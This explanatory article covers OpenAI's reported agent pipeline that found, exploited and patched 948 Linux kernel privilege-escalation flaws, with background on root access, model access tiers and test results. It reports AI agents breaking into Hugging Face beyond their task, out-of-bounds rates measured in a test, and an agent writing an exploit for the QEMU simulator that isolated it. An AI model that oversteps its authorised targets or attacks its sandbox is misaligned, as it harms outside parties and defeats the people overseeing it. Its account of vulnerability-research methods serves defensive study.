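# OpenAI's AI-agent analysis of the Linux kernel and its 948 privilege-escalation flaws (November 2026)

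## The Linux kernel, root access and OpenAI's November 2026 announcement

In October 2026 OpenAI set a group of AI agents to work on the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code reader or a test machine. In one run the agents found 948 flaws that each allow someone with an ordinary account to take full control of a machine. They wrote a working attack program for each flaw and also drafted repairs. OpenAI announced the results on 4 November in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, a research post that puts the cost of the model use at $1.2 million. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI counts 588 of the flaws as previously unknown. Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, published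 on the Czech site Root.cz, is the source for the October date of the run.

### The kernel, root and local privilege escalation

A program on a Linux machine must go through the kernel to read a disk, send data over a network or get more memory. Before carrying out a request, the kernel checks whether the user who started the program has a right to that file or device. The kernel also keeps programs out of one another's memory. It can do this because the processor gives it powers that ordinary programs lack. A mistake in the kernel may disable the checks on which every other program relies.

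Root, the administrator account, is exempt from most of those checks. It can read and change everything on a Linux machine, including other people's files, the installed software and the logs that would record an intrusion. A local privilege escalation (LPE) is a flaw that lets someone who already has an ordinary account or a running program on a machine become root.

Local flaws are serious even though an attacker needs access to the machine first, because many services give their users that access. A university server or a web host gives ordinary accounts to hundreds of people who have no reason to trust each other, and the kernel separates them. Much of cloud computing relies on containers, which are packaged programs that run isolated from each other but share one kernel. A program that becomes root through a kernel flaw can often escape its container and reach the others.

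Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, ranked these dangers in its advice on Copy Fail, a kernel flaw made public in April 2026. It put the highest risk on clusters where several customers' containers share machines, shared servers that build and test submitted code, and sandboxes where AI systems run code. Where each customer has a separate computer or virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel), Bugcrowd advised only the standard priority, because the damage stays inside that machine.

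Android phones also run on a Linux kernel. Android gives each app its own restricted identity, but a kernel flaw could in principle let a harmless-looking app take full control of the phone. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report, describes tests on typical Linux distributions, the ready-made versions of Linux that people install on servers and PCs, so those tests don't show how many of the 948 flaws affect phones. An LPE is also useful as the second step of a break-in. An attacker who gets in through a faulty website or a stolen password often lands in an account with few rights, and can then use the LPE to take control of the whole machine.

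Even specialists grade such flaws differently. Some public databases rated Copy Fail as medium severity, while Ubuntu, a widely used Linux distribution, scored it 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high (Borecraft, 2026). The rating depends largely on whether the scorer has in mind a machine with one user or a thousand.

### Flaw, exploit, patch and CVE number

Accounts of the run repeatedly use four terms. A flaw is a defect in the kernel's code. An exploit is a working program that uses a flaw to gain something the user should not have. A patch is a change to the source code meant to remove the flaw. A CVE number, such as CVE-2026-31431, is the flaw's label in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which people use to be sure they mean the same defect.

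The figure of 948 counts distinct flaws for which the agents had a working exploit, not accepted patches or CVE numbers. A flaw can sit in the code for decades without an exploit, a patch or a CVE number, and a patch protects nobody until a maintainer, the developer responsible for that part of the kernel, accepts it and the owners of machines install the new version. News reports on OpenAI's run mixed up these terms. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, wrote that the experiment had "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 loopholes, but a few paragraphs later described candidate patches for human review. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian report *OpenAI випустив нову модель кібербезпеки*, understated the result by calling the 948 flaws potential problems.

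### AI and kernel flaws before the October run

Language models had been finding kernel flaws for more than a year by then. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used flaws he had found while checking one component of the kernel by hand as a quick test of o3, then a new OpenAI model. The model led him to a flaw that nobody had reported, now CVE-2025-37899, which an attacker could reach over a network. Heelan wrote in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he used only the model's programming interface, with no tools or chain of agents.

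Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told a security conference in 2026 that he had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the kernel. One had gone unnoticed for 23 years. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes him as saying, "I have never found one of these in my life before." Anthropic also reported that its model Mythos Preview had autonomously produced local privilege-escalation exploits for Linux, which goes further than pointing a human expert to suspicious code.

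Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw, drew server administrators' attention to the subject in April 2026. Researchers at the security firm Theori found it with their AI system, Xint Code. Bugcrowd reports that this took about an hour and a single prompt, and The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”* also gives the time as about an hour. One short public exploit worked on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE, so a large share of the world's servers needed the same fix at once. Dirty Frag, another kernel flaw found with AI assistance, dates from the same spring.

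OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a direct forerunner of the company's kernel analysis on 22 June 2026. This was a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits to help the maintainers of open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and change. Trail of Bits engineers worked full-time on 19 projects with GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier OpenAI security model. They found hundreds of security issues and had dozens of patches accepted into the official source code. They checked every finding by hand before a maintainer saw it, because models "produce a high volume of false positives" and many maintainers already had more reports than they could sort.

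OpenAI included its Linux kernel results in the same announcement as part of its wider security work, although the kernel was not among the first participants it named, which included cURL, Python and Go. In a body of kernel code that runs to over 30 million lines, GPT-5.5-Cyber picked out the parts that matter for security and flagged possible issues there, which the system then tested on running machines. OpenAI reported hundreds of issues. For a subset of them, the system automatically produced demonstrations, consisting of 24 local privilege-escalation exploits and 8 information leaks, which reveal protected memory without giving control of the machine.

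The count rose roughly fortyfold, from 24 to 948, in a little over four months. A better model may not account for all of the rise, because a larger search finds more flaws and OpenAI gave no budget for the June work. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, is a closer comparison. According to Shao, the October run found more than five times as many exploitable flaws as the July study.

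### Which model did the work

OpenAI referred only to "our cyber model" in the summary of its research post. A day later, on 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) says that OpenAI credited the new model in that launch post with helping the automated system achieve its Linux results, and Shao and Сизов reported the same. OpenNET instead attributes the analysis and the exploits to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber.

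The evidence favours GPT-6 Cyber as the model OpenAI used. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 5 November 2026) and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026) both attribute the work to an unreleased OpenAI cyber model. Neither of OpenNET's candidates fits that description, because Trail of Bits had GPT-5.5-Cyber by June and OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August.

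OpenNET's version probably conflates separate campaigns. Its report ties the October search to Patch the Planet, where GPT-5.5-Cyber did the Linux work. OpenAI's research post also has a section on how stronger models find more vulnerabilities, where older models would naturally appear. So GPT-6 Cyber carried out the October search before any customer could use it.

### What GPT-6 Cyber is, and who may use it

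GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model OpenAI launched in September 2026, with extra training for authorised vulnerability research. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) counts it as the company's fourth security model of the year. One reason to build such models is that general ones refuse most of this work. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber's predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95% of requests for advanced security tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

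It is less clear how much more GPT-6 Cyber can do than Astra. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber higher on most security tasks. Irregular, an outside AI security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. Finding flaws in a kernel and developing a working exploit for each is that kind of task, so Irregular's more modest assessment is compatible with OpenAI's kernel results.

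OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised. This had become a concern after July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a hard task and surrounds it with services that are made easy to compromise but are off limits. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

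OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity. This is the top tier of the Preparedness Framework, the document in which the company defines dangerous levels of capability and plans its precautions for each. GPT-5.6-Cyber had reached only the tier below, High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition, and a model can meet it in either of two ways:

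- It can find zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) of every severity and build working exploits for them, without human help, in many real and well-defended critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI first used the tier as a precaution. On 7 August, while Astra was still in development, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model met the Critical definition. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Astra launched in September with a Critical rating, which GPT-6 Cyber also received. Riley mentions that neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, so a Critical rating doesn't prove that a model can break into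 any system. The October run is relevant to the zero-day half of the definition, at least for one widely used system, because hundreds of the flaws were new.

The rating helps explain the narrow release. OpenAI sells security access through a programme called Daybreak, which it split into two tiers in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red covers simulated attacks, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and developing exploits. At first, only a selected group of approved Red customers received GPT-6 Cyber, through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool Codex. Requests through the interface have to come from approved networks by default. The company planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks.

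Some of the security professionals Daybreak is meant to serve say it restricts access too tightly. They told the press that attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models while defenders wait for approval. Сизов reports that Daybreak has only thousands of participants. OpenAI defends the restrictions on the grounds that the skills GPT-6 Cyber uses to confirm a kernel flaw for a maintainer would be equally useful to an attacker.

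## How the agents searched the code and reproduced suspected flaws

OpenAI built its system as a pipeline of automated stages, each working on the output of the one before. The first stage searched the kernel's source code for suspected flaws, and the second tried to trigger each one on a test machine. Later stages wrote the exploits and the patches. Antipov (2026), in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, dates the run to mid-October 2026 and reports that the agents studied the current kernel code in an isolated environment.

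OpenAI announced Patch the Planet in June with the stated aim of strengthening "the critical open-source software the world relies on", which includes the kernel. The kernel also suits an automated experiment because its source code is public, so agents can read all of it, and it can run inside a virtual machine, so they can crash it thousands of times without disturbing a real server.

### Scout agents: choosing what to read

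OpenAI split the search between two kinds of agent, scouts and analysts. The scouts read source code without running it and picked out parts for close study. They chose 5,034 areas totaling 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the code, according to Antipov. OpenNET gives the same line count and share. These figures imply that the code has roughly 40 million lines and that the average area has about 560, short enough for an agent to read in full.

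Without the scouts, the analysts would have had about fourteen times as much code to examine. But a flaw in the 93% of the code that the scouts leave out never reaches an analyst, so the later stages can't catch it. Picking harmless code is a less serious mistake, because it only wastes some of an analyst's time.

### Analyst agents: finding candidates

The analysts then examined the chosen areas and produced 2,308 candidates. A candidate is a suspected flaw that nobody has yet reproduced. Antipov says this step took 12 hours. That is about seven areas a minute, so many agents must have been working at once. On average, they reported a little under one candidate for every two areas, or one for every 1,200 lines.

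An analyst can misjudge a piece of kernel code because it usually depends on code elsewhere. Suppose a function copies data into a space of fixed size without checking whether the data fits. The data can't overflow the space if every function that calls this one checks the length first, perhaps in a different file, but the code looks seriously flawed when read alone. An agent with a code reader can look up the calling functions, but it has to realise that it should, and it has to find all of them. If it overlooks the check, it reports a false alarm.

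A flaw can also lie in how distant pieces of code interact. Two functions may each be correct under their own assumptions while those assumptions contradict each other. An analyst who studies either function alone will miss the flaw.

### Why a plausible report is not enough

False alarms are an old problem in software security, and language models have made it worse because they write convincingly. An AI report can name real functions, describe a believable sequence of events and include a neat patch, yet be wrong because the model missed one check in the code. The maintainer has to work through the code to find that out, which can take much longer than the model took to write the report.

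Trail of Bits engineers checked candidates by hand for Patch the Planet, but this would have been slow for the October run. Even at an hour per candidate, one specialist would have needed more than a year of 40-hour weeks to assess all 2,308. OpenAI therefore automated the first check as well, and people then reviewed the material before it went to maintainers.

The first comment under OpenNET's report asked how many of the 948 exploits the AI had hallucinated. Reproducing a flaw is a good answer to that doubt because it gives other people a test they can repeat. A maintainer who receives a program that triggers the flaw can run it, see the error, apply the patch and run it again.

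### Validation: triggering the flaws on test machines

In the validation stage, agents wrote a test program for each suspected flaw and ran it in a virtual machine with tools that detect memory errors. Many memory errors have no visible effect at first. A program may read or overwrite a few bytes that belong to something else, and the machine may run for hours before it fails, or never fail. The detection tools report the improper access when it happens and record which code was responsible. The virtual machine keeps any damage away from other systems, and the agents can restore it to a clean state after a crash.

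OpenNET describes the test programs as prototype exploits, which agents later developed into full exploits. A prototype only had to show that the error was real, not give anyone root access.

The agents reproduced 1,724 of the 2,308 candidates, or 74.7%. Several news reports start with the 1,724 figure. Axios, as quoted by Slashdot, wrote that the system "identified 1,724 security flaws", and OpenNET also presents the 1,724 as the flaws OpenAI found. Neither mentions the 2,308 candidates, so their readers can't tell how many the agents failed to reproduce.

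The 1,724 reproduced flaws may also include duplicates. The only removal of duplicates Antipov mentions came after the exploit stage and produced the final count of 948. If the agents did no earlier sorting, analysts who came to the same flaw from different directions may have reported it twice. A reproduced flaw also does not necessarily let an attacker become root. Some flaws can only crash a machine or reveal a little protected memory.

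Validation can also mislead if an agent counts every crash as a success, because the fault may lie in the test equipment. OpenNET describes an agent whose attempts to attack a suspected kernel flaw kept ending in a crash. The agent worked out that the cause was a bug in QEMU, the program that simulated the test machine, and included that bug in its report. An agent in the next stage then wrote an exploit for QEMU.

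The same episode also matters for the experiment's safety, because QEMU helped isolate the tests from the outside. In the worst case, a flaw in the simulator can let a program escape the simulated machine and reach the real one. Anyone who runs thousands of attack programs written by an AI model therefore needs further barriers around the virtual machines.

### The quarter that dropped out

The agents failed to reproduce 584 candidates, about 25% of the total. Antipov says the system lacked the time or the right conditions to reproduce them. By his account, many of the 584 remain unresolved, so the 25% is not a false-alarm rate.

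Tests can fail to reproduce a real flaw. Some errors occur only when two operations overlap within a tiny fraction of a second, so a test may fail a thousand times before it succeeds. Others need a device or setting that the virtual machine doesn't have. In both cases the test program runs and triggers nothing, so the agent sees the same result as it would for a false alarm.

If the successful tests are sound, about 75% of the analysts' candidates were real flaws even if all 584 were false alarms. That is a high rate for a search that began with only source code. The true rate is almost certainly between 75% and 100%, because an agent that pursues a false alarm will also run out of time eventually.

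OpenAI counted only the flaws its agents reproduced. This probably excluded some real flaws, but it kept hundreds of doubtful reports out of the later stages. The discarded candidates may still be worth retesting with more time or on different machines.

### How many flaws the search missed

The 75% yield is the share of reported candidates that the agents reproduced, so it does not measure how many flaws they missed. Two searches could each reproduce three quarters of their candidates even if one found nearly every flaw in the code and the other found one in ten. Nobody knows how many flaws the Linux kernel contained, so the yield cannot show what share of them the agents found.

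Scaling up the result doesn't give a reliable estimate for the whole kernel. The agents reproduced 1,724 flaws in 7% of the code, which would scale to almost 25,000. But the scouts chose that 7% because it looked promising, so if they chose well, the rest should contain fewer flaws per line. How many fewer depends on how well they chose, which the published figures don't measure.

OpenAI's July study found roughly 190 local privilege escalations, judging by the fivefold increase since then. Fikar points out that the count rose even though maintainers had kept patching the kernel in the meantime. A larger search may explain part of the increase, but most of the October flaws were probably already in the kernel in July, since a large body of old code changes only slightly in three months. The July list was therefore far from complete, and the October list may be as well.

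Statisticians can use the overlap between two independent searches of the same code to estimate how many flaws both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. If one search finds 1,000 flaws and another finds 800, with 400 appearing in both, the second search found 40% of the first search's flaws. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there are about 2,000 in total. The two searches together found 1,400, so about 600 remain.

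This estimate tends to be too low for software, because both searches find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Two runs with the same model would be especially prone to this, because they would miss the same kinds of flaws. A second run over the same version of the kernel with a different model would still give a rough estimate of how many flaws were missed, which a single run can't provide.

### Thirty hours or ten days

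Press reports disagree about how long the work took. Amprazis (2026), in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*, an article on the Greek site Techmaniacs, writes that the system found and confirmed the 948 flaws in about 30 hours. Antipov writes that the search took 12 hours and that the 30 hours covered only the reproduction that followed. Antipov also mentions a ten-day study, by the end of which maintainers had already fixed some of the flaws.

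Antipov's version is more credible because it gives a separate time for each stage, but it is unclear whether the 30 hours include the 12. If reproduction began only after the search ended, the two stages took 42 hours in total. They may instead have overlapped, since an agent could start testing a candidate as soon as an analyst reported it, in which case 30 hours could cover both. Either way, the agents went from selected source code to 1,724 reproduced flaws in less than two days.

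Amprazis probably combined the time for reproduction with the result of a later stage. Developing exploits for 948 flaws was a separate, difficult job that would have fit into the same 30 hours only if some agents had worked on exploits while others were still reproducing flaws. The ten days plausibly cover the whole study, including work that depended on people outside OpenAI. Ten days from mid-October would end in the last third of the month, a week or two before OpenAI published its results.

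The 30 hours are also a poor measure of the amount of work involved. Agents can test many candidates in parallel, so half as many agents would have taken about twice as long to do the same work. OpenAI's agents reproduced almost one flaw a minute on average, although a single test may have taken hours.

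## How 948 flaws were shown to give root access

The validation stage reproduced 1,724 flaws, but many such flaws only crash the machine. A user who crashes a shared server interrupts everyone else's work but gains no new rights. OpenAI therefore added a stage that its research post calls "exploitability assessment". Agents tried to turn the reproduced flaws into exploits that an ordinary user could run to become root. They succeeded for 948 distinct flaws, or 55% of the 1,724. For another 291, they wrote programs that leak protected memory.

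It is easy to check whether an exploit works, because Linux records which account each program runs under. If a program starts under an ordinary account and ends up running as root, the exploit works, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

The count of leaks varies slightly between reports. Fikar gives 219, but Antipov and OpenNET both give 291, so Fikar probably swapped two digits.

An exploit also helps maintainers decide what to fix first, because two memory errors can look alike in the source code even though one lets an attacker take control of the machine and the other only crashes it. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber in the same way on the Firefox web browser. It showed that 30 known issues were more severe than earlier reports had suggested, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

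### What "distinct" means

The agents wrote 1,169 working exploits for root access. OpenAI reduced these to 948 distinct flaws after comparing the variants and the fixes they required, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). Presumably, two exploits count as one flaw if the same fix would stop both. For example, two agents might reach the same missing check by different routes and write quite different exploits that a single patch would defeat. If a programmer has copied the same mistake into three places, each place may need its own repair, and the count could be three.

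On this reading, the kernel needs roughly 948 separate repairs. That figure is more useful to maintainers than 1,169, which depends partly on how often agents happened to work on the same problem.

The 55% success rate is uncertain because the 1,724 entries may still include duplicates. If each of the 1,169 exploits belongs to a different entry, the agents succeeded with 68% of the entries. The share of distinct reproduced flaws that give root access is therefore probably between 55% and 68%.

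OpenAI also had to make sure that each exploit used the flaw it was meant to test. Antipov reports that in an early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks reached root through a different flaw. OpenAI then tightened the procedure. This mistake is easy to make in a kernel with hundreds of exploitable flaws, because an agent that fails to get root access through one flaw may find another that works.

An exploit matched to the wrong flaw still reveals a real danger, since the program does become root. But the flaw under test may be harmless, and two entries in the list may rest on the same exploitable flaw. At the early run's error rate of 10%, about 95 of the 948 would be doubtful. One way to catch these errors is to patch only the flaw under test and run the exploit again. If the exploit still works, it depends on something else. OpenAI's pipeline produced patches as well as exploits, so OpenAI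 had what it needed to run this check.

### The flaws that gave neither root nor a leak

Roughly 260 to 485 reproduced flaws yielded neither root access nor a leak, depending on how many duplicates the 1,724 contain. The agents may have failed because a flaw can only crash the machine, or because they lacked the skill to exploit it, so these flaws can't be called harmless.

Whether a flaw can be turned into a working exploit depends heavily on the attacker, as an Anthropic experiment in early 2026 showed. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws, but in several hundred attempts it only twice turned those it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine (the part that runs code from web pages) into working exploits. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with the newer Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times and got partway in 29 more cases. Someone judging the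 danger by the older model's results would have dismissed nearly all of those flaws.

OpenAI's June work had the same gap, producing only 24 root exploits from hundreds of possible kernel issues. By October the agents could exploit more than half of the flaws they reproduced. Some of the remaining flaws may well prove exploitable when someone tries again with a stronger model, so maintainers have a reason to fix them too.

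Leaks also deserve more attention than their ranking below the 948 flaws suggests. They can expose passwords, encryption keys and other users' data held in the kernel's memory, and attackers use them as one part of a larger attack.

### The test machines

The agents had to gain root access on virtual machines that ran a standard Linux distribution with its security protections on. Researchers sometimes switch protections off to demonstrate an exploit, which makes the work easier but the result less relevant to real systems. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI had not deliberately weakened the environment. OpenNET refers to typical distributions in the plural, so it is unclear whether OpenAI tested one or several.

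OpenNET lists four of the protections. Two restrict the kernel's access to the memory of ordinary programs, so that an attacker can't easily make it use data or code planted there. A third places the kernel at an unpredictable position in memory each time the machine starts. The fourth checks the size of data that the kernel copies to and from programs. All four make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, and many Linux machines use them by default.

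The 948 exploits therefore work under realistic conditions, but not on every Linux machine. Antipov points out that OpenAI tested them on particular configurations. A server is safe from a given exploit if its owner has removed or disabled the affected part of the kernel. OpenAI's test in a stricter environment showed how much this can help.

### From 948 to 21 in the kernelCTF environment

Google's ongoing kernelCTF competition pays researchers for exploits against a hardened Linux kernel. Its test environment adds protections and gives ordinary users access to much less of the kernel's code. OpenNET reports that 21 of OpenAI's privilege-escalation exploits and 25 of its leak exploits worked there.

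| Type of exploit | Standard distribution | kernelCTF environment | Share that still worked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Root access | 948 | 21 | 2.2% |
| Information leak | 291 | 25 | 8.6% |

OpenNET misnames the model used in the run, so its report warrants some caution, but its main figures match those in Antipov and Radar Digital.

For comparison, specialists competing at kernelCTF had demonstrated 26 privilege-escalation exploits in 2026 by early November, according to OpenNET. One run of OpenAI's pipeline produced 21 against a target that Google designed to resist them. The comparison is a little unfair to the contestants, because the 26 include only the exploits they chose to submit, and they had to reach each flaw before rivals exploited it or maintainers fixed it. Even so, those 21 exploits are arguably a more impressive result than 948 against a standard installation.

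The other 927 exploits failed, and there are several possible reasons:

- The restricted environment may leave out the faulty code or prevent ordinary users from reaching it.
- The additional protections may stop an exploit even though the user can reach the flaw.
- An exploit written for one version and configuration of the kernel may fail on another for trivial reasons, and might work after some adjustment.

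The leaks offer a rough way to separate these effects. If restricted access alone explains the fall from 291 leaks to 25, and the two kinds of flaw are spread through the code in the same way, the same restriction would have cut the 948 root exploits to about 81. Extra protections and mismatched configurations would account for the remaining fall from 81 to 21. These assumptions are crude, but the estimate suggests that restricted access explains most of the fall in root exploits.

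Security engineers call this reducing the attack surface, meaning the amount of code an attacker can reach. The kernel is large because it has to support a very wide range of hardware and uses, but any one machine needs only a small part of it. General-purpose distributions make much of the kernel available by default because their maintainers can't know which part each machine will need. A server's operator usually does know, and can remove unused features or restrict them to the administrator.

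This defence also works against flaws nobody has found yet, because ordinary users can't exploit any flaw in an unused feature they can't reach. A patch removes only one flaw, which somebody has to discover first. The drawback is that somebody may turn out to need the feature, so the approach is easier for a cloud company running thousands of identical machines than for the makers of a distribution that has to suit everybody.

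The fall from 948 to 21 exploitable flaws probably overstates how well the restricted environment protects against an attacker who prepares for it. The scouts selected code partly because a user with few rights could reach it, according to Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026). If they judged this by a standard distribution, the agents spent much of their effort on code that such a user can't reach in the restricted environment. A search focused on the code that is still reachable there might well find more than 21 exploitable flaws.

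Restricting access helps by making working exploits rarer and harder to find, but an attacker needs only one. A machine with 21 known ways to become root is therefore still insecure until its owner patches them. According to Antipov, OpenAI recommends both isolating programs more strongly and patching faster.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 flaws

In OpenAI's July study, GPT-5.6 Sol identified and exploited 166 distinct privilege-escalation flaws. The October total of 948 is 5.7 times as high. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI ran both models in the same research harness, the software that gives a model tasks, tools and test machines. Using the same harness matters because a better one can make an old model look much more capable.

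Several other things changed between the runs.

| | July run | October run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Research harness | Same | Same |
| Kernel | July version | Three months newer |
| API cost | $513,690 | $1,213,430 |
| Distinct flaws exploited for root | 166 | 948 |
| API cost per flaw | About $3,090 | About $1,280 |

The newer kernel made the October task slightly harder, but OpenAI also spent 2.4 times as much, which made a high count easier to reach. The number of exploited flaws rose by a factor of 5.7, and the number per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.4.

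Sol would probably have found fewer than about 390 flaws with the October model's budget. That figure assumes that every flaw costs the same to find, but a search usually finds the easy flaws first and each further one costs more. At equal spending, the October model would therefore likely find between 2.4 and 5.7 times as many flaws as Sol. Dollars are also an imperfect measure of effort, because OpenAI can charge different prices for different models.

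Refusals could also distort the comparison. Sol normally refuses nearly all requests for advanced security work, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it answers only 2.0% of them even for users with Daybreak Blue access. It could hardly have written 166 exploits under those restrictions, so OpenAI must have relaxed them for the July run. If some refusals remained, part of the gap between the models is due to refusals rather than skill.

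The comparison also mixes two kinds of improvement, since GPT-6 Cyber belongs to a newer generation and has extra security training. An outside test helps separate them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the general model behind GPT-6 Cyber, on 226 hacking challenges built around real systems. Astra solved 86, about 2.5 times as many as Sol's 34. Irregular also rated Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as broadly comparable except on long tasks, so much of the progress between July and October probably came from the newer general model.

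### ExploitGym

ExploitGym is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that covers only the last part of this work. An agent receives an input that triggers a known flaw and must turn it into a working exploit. The 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and in the Linux kernel. The designers vary which protections are on to measure how much each one hinders the agents. ExploitGym came out of a research collaboration led by the University of California, Berkeley, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), though Bot Mutiny calls it an OpenAI evaluation.

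GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber 登场，性能提高 51%*, calculates this as a gain of 16.4 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 51%. The score isn't directly comparable with the 55% from the kernel run, because ExploitGym has a different mix of targets and protections.

Scores from different OpenAI announcements don't seem to be comparable either. In June, CyberMaterial reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is higher than the 32.1% OpenAI now gives its successor. But when the successor came out in August, The Hacker News reported that it had beaten GPT-5.5-Cyber on the same benchmark. These results are consistent only if OpenAI changed the test conditions, perhaps the time limit, the selection of tasks or the protections. Comparing 32.1% with 48.5% is safer, since OpenAI published those two scores together.

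The gain on ExploitGym was 50%, while the kernel run improved by a factor of 5.7. This gap may partly reflect the comparisons themselves, which involve different older models and, in the kernel's case, different budgets. A pipeline would also be expected to show larger jumps, because a flaw counts only if it passes through the search, the reproduction and the exploitability test, so improvements at each stage multiply. A model that did 80% better at all three would end up with almost six times as many exploited flaws. It is therefore risky to forecast the next run's results from a benchmark that tests only one stage.

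### At least ten new exploitation techniques

OpenAI also found that the agents had used at least ten previously unknown exploitation techniques, which are general methods for turning a certain kind of error into control of the machine. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI found these ten in a sample of 166 exploits, and the outside experts it consulted did not recognise them. OpenAI has kept the technical details secret for security reasons.

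The sample contains 166 exploits, which is also the number of flaws that Sol exploited in July. OpenAI may have examined the July exploits, which its experts would have had more time to study. In that case, the older general model invented at least some of the techniques. Slashdot, relaying Axios, instead links the techniques to the system that used GPT-6 Cyber. The match may also be a coincidence or an error in Radar Digital's report. If the sample did come from the October run, OpenAI examined exploits for only about a sixth of the distinct flaws, and the remaining exploits may contain further techniques.

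The experts can only judge whether a technique is "previously unknown" by comparing it with what they have read or seen, and a criminal group or intelligence service that had discovered the same method would have kept it secret. The finding is still important evidence about the models, because it is hard to explain as repetition of published attacks from their training data.

New techniques concern defenders because they can remain useful after maintainers repair a flaw. The repair stops an exploit for that flaw from working on updated machines, but an attacker may be able to apply the same technique to the next flaw of the same kind. Kernel developers design many protections with known techniques in mind, and security software often looks for signs of those techniques on a running machine, so an attack that works differently may get past both.

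The same property can help defenders. If developers understand a technique, they may be able to block it throughout the kernel and so weaken many exploits at once, including exploits for flaws that nobody has found. To do this, the people who build the kernel's protections need the details that OpenAI is withholding from the public. A private disclosure would let them start before attackers can read about the techniques.

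## How patches were written, reviewed and reported to maintainers

After showing that a flaw gave root access, the agents wrote a patch for it. They produced 948 patches, one for each distinct flaw, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux*. When the ten-day study ended, maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the kernel's main source code, and people outside OpenAI had done some of that work.

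### Drafting a patch

A patch for a memory error is often only a few lines long. If a function copies data into a fixed-size space without checking the length, the obvious repair is to add the check. Deciding where to put it is harder. A check inside the function covers every caller, but it may slow down code that runs millions of times a second, or reject data that some callers legitimately send. A check in the one caller that the exploit used avoids those problems but leaves the other callers vulnerable. The agent also has to choose what the kernel does when the check fails, such as returning an error or cutting the data short, and the choice may affect existing programs.

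Unlike most people who write such patches, OpenAI's agents already had a working exploit for every flaw, so they could test a patch by building the kernel with it and running the exploit again. They had written 1,169 exploits for the 948 flaws, so for some flaws they could run more than one, which could reveal a patch that blocked one exploit without fixing the underlying cause.

A patch can pass this test and still be wrong, because rerunning the old exploits won't reveal some mistakes. The patch may block the route the known exploits take but leave another open. It may stop the attack by breaking a feature people use, which would violate kernel developers' long-standing rule against updates that break working programs. Or it may introduce a new flaw, for instance by freeing memory that another part of the kernel still needs.

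OpenAI's pipeline validated the 948 flaws and generated patches for them. The summary of OpenAI's post states that the pipeline "validated and generated patches for" the flaws, which could be misread to mean that OpenAI validated the patches. A second description on the same page has the clearer wording "found, validated, and generated patches for".

### What people checked

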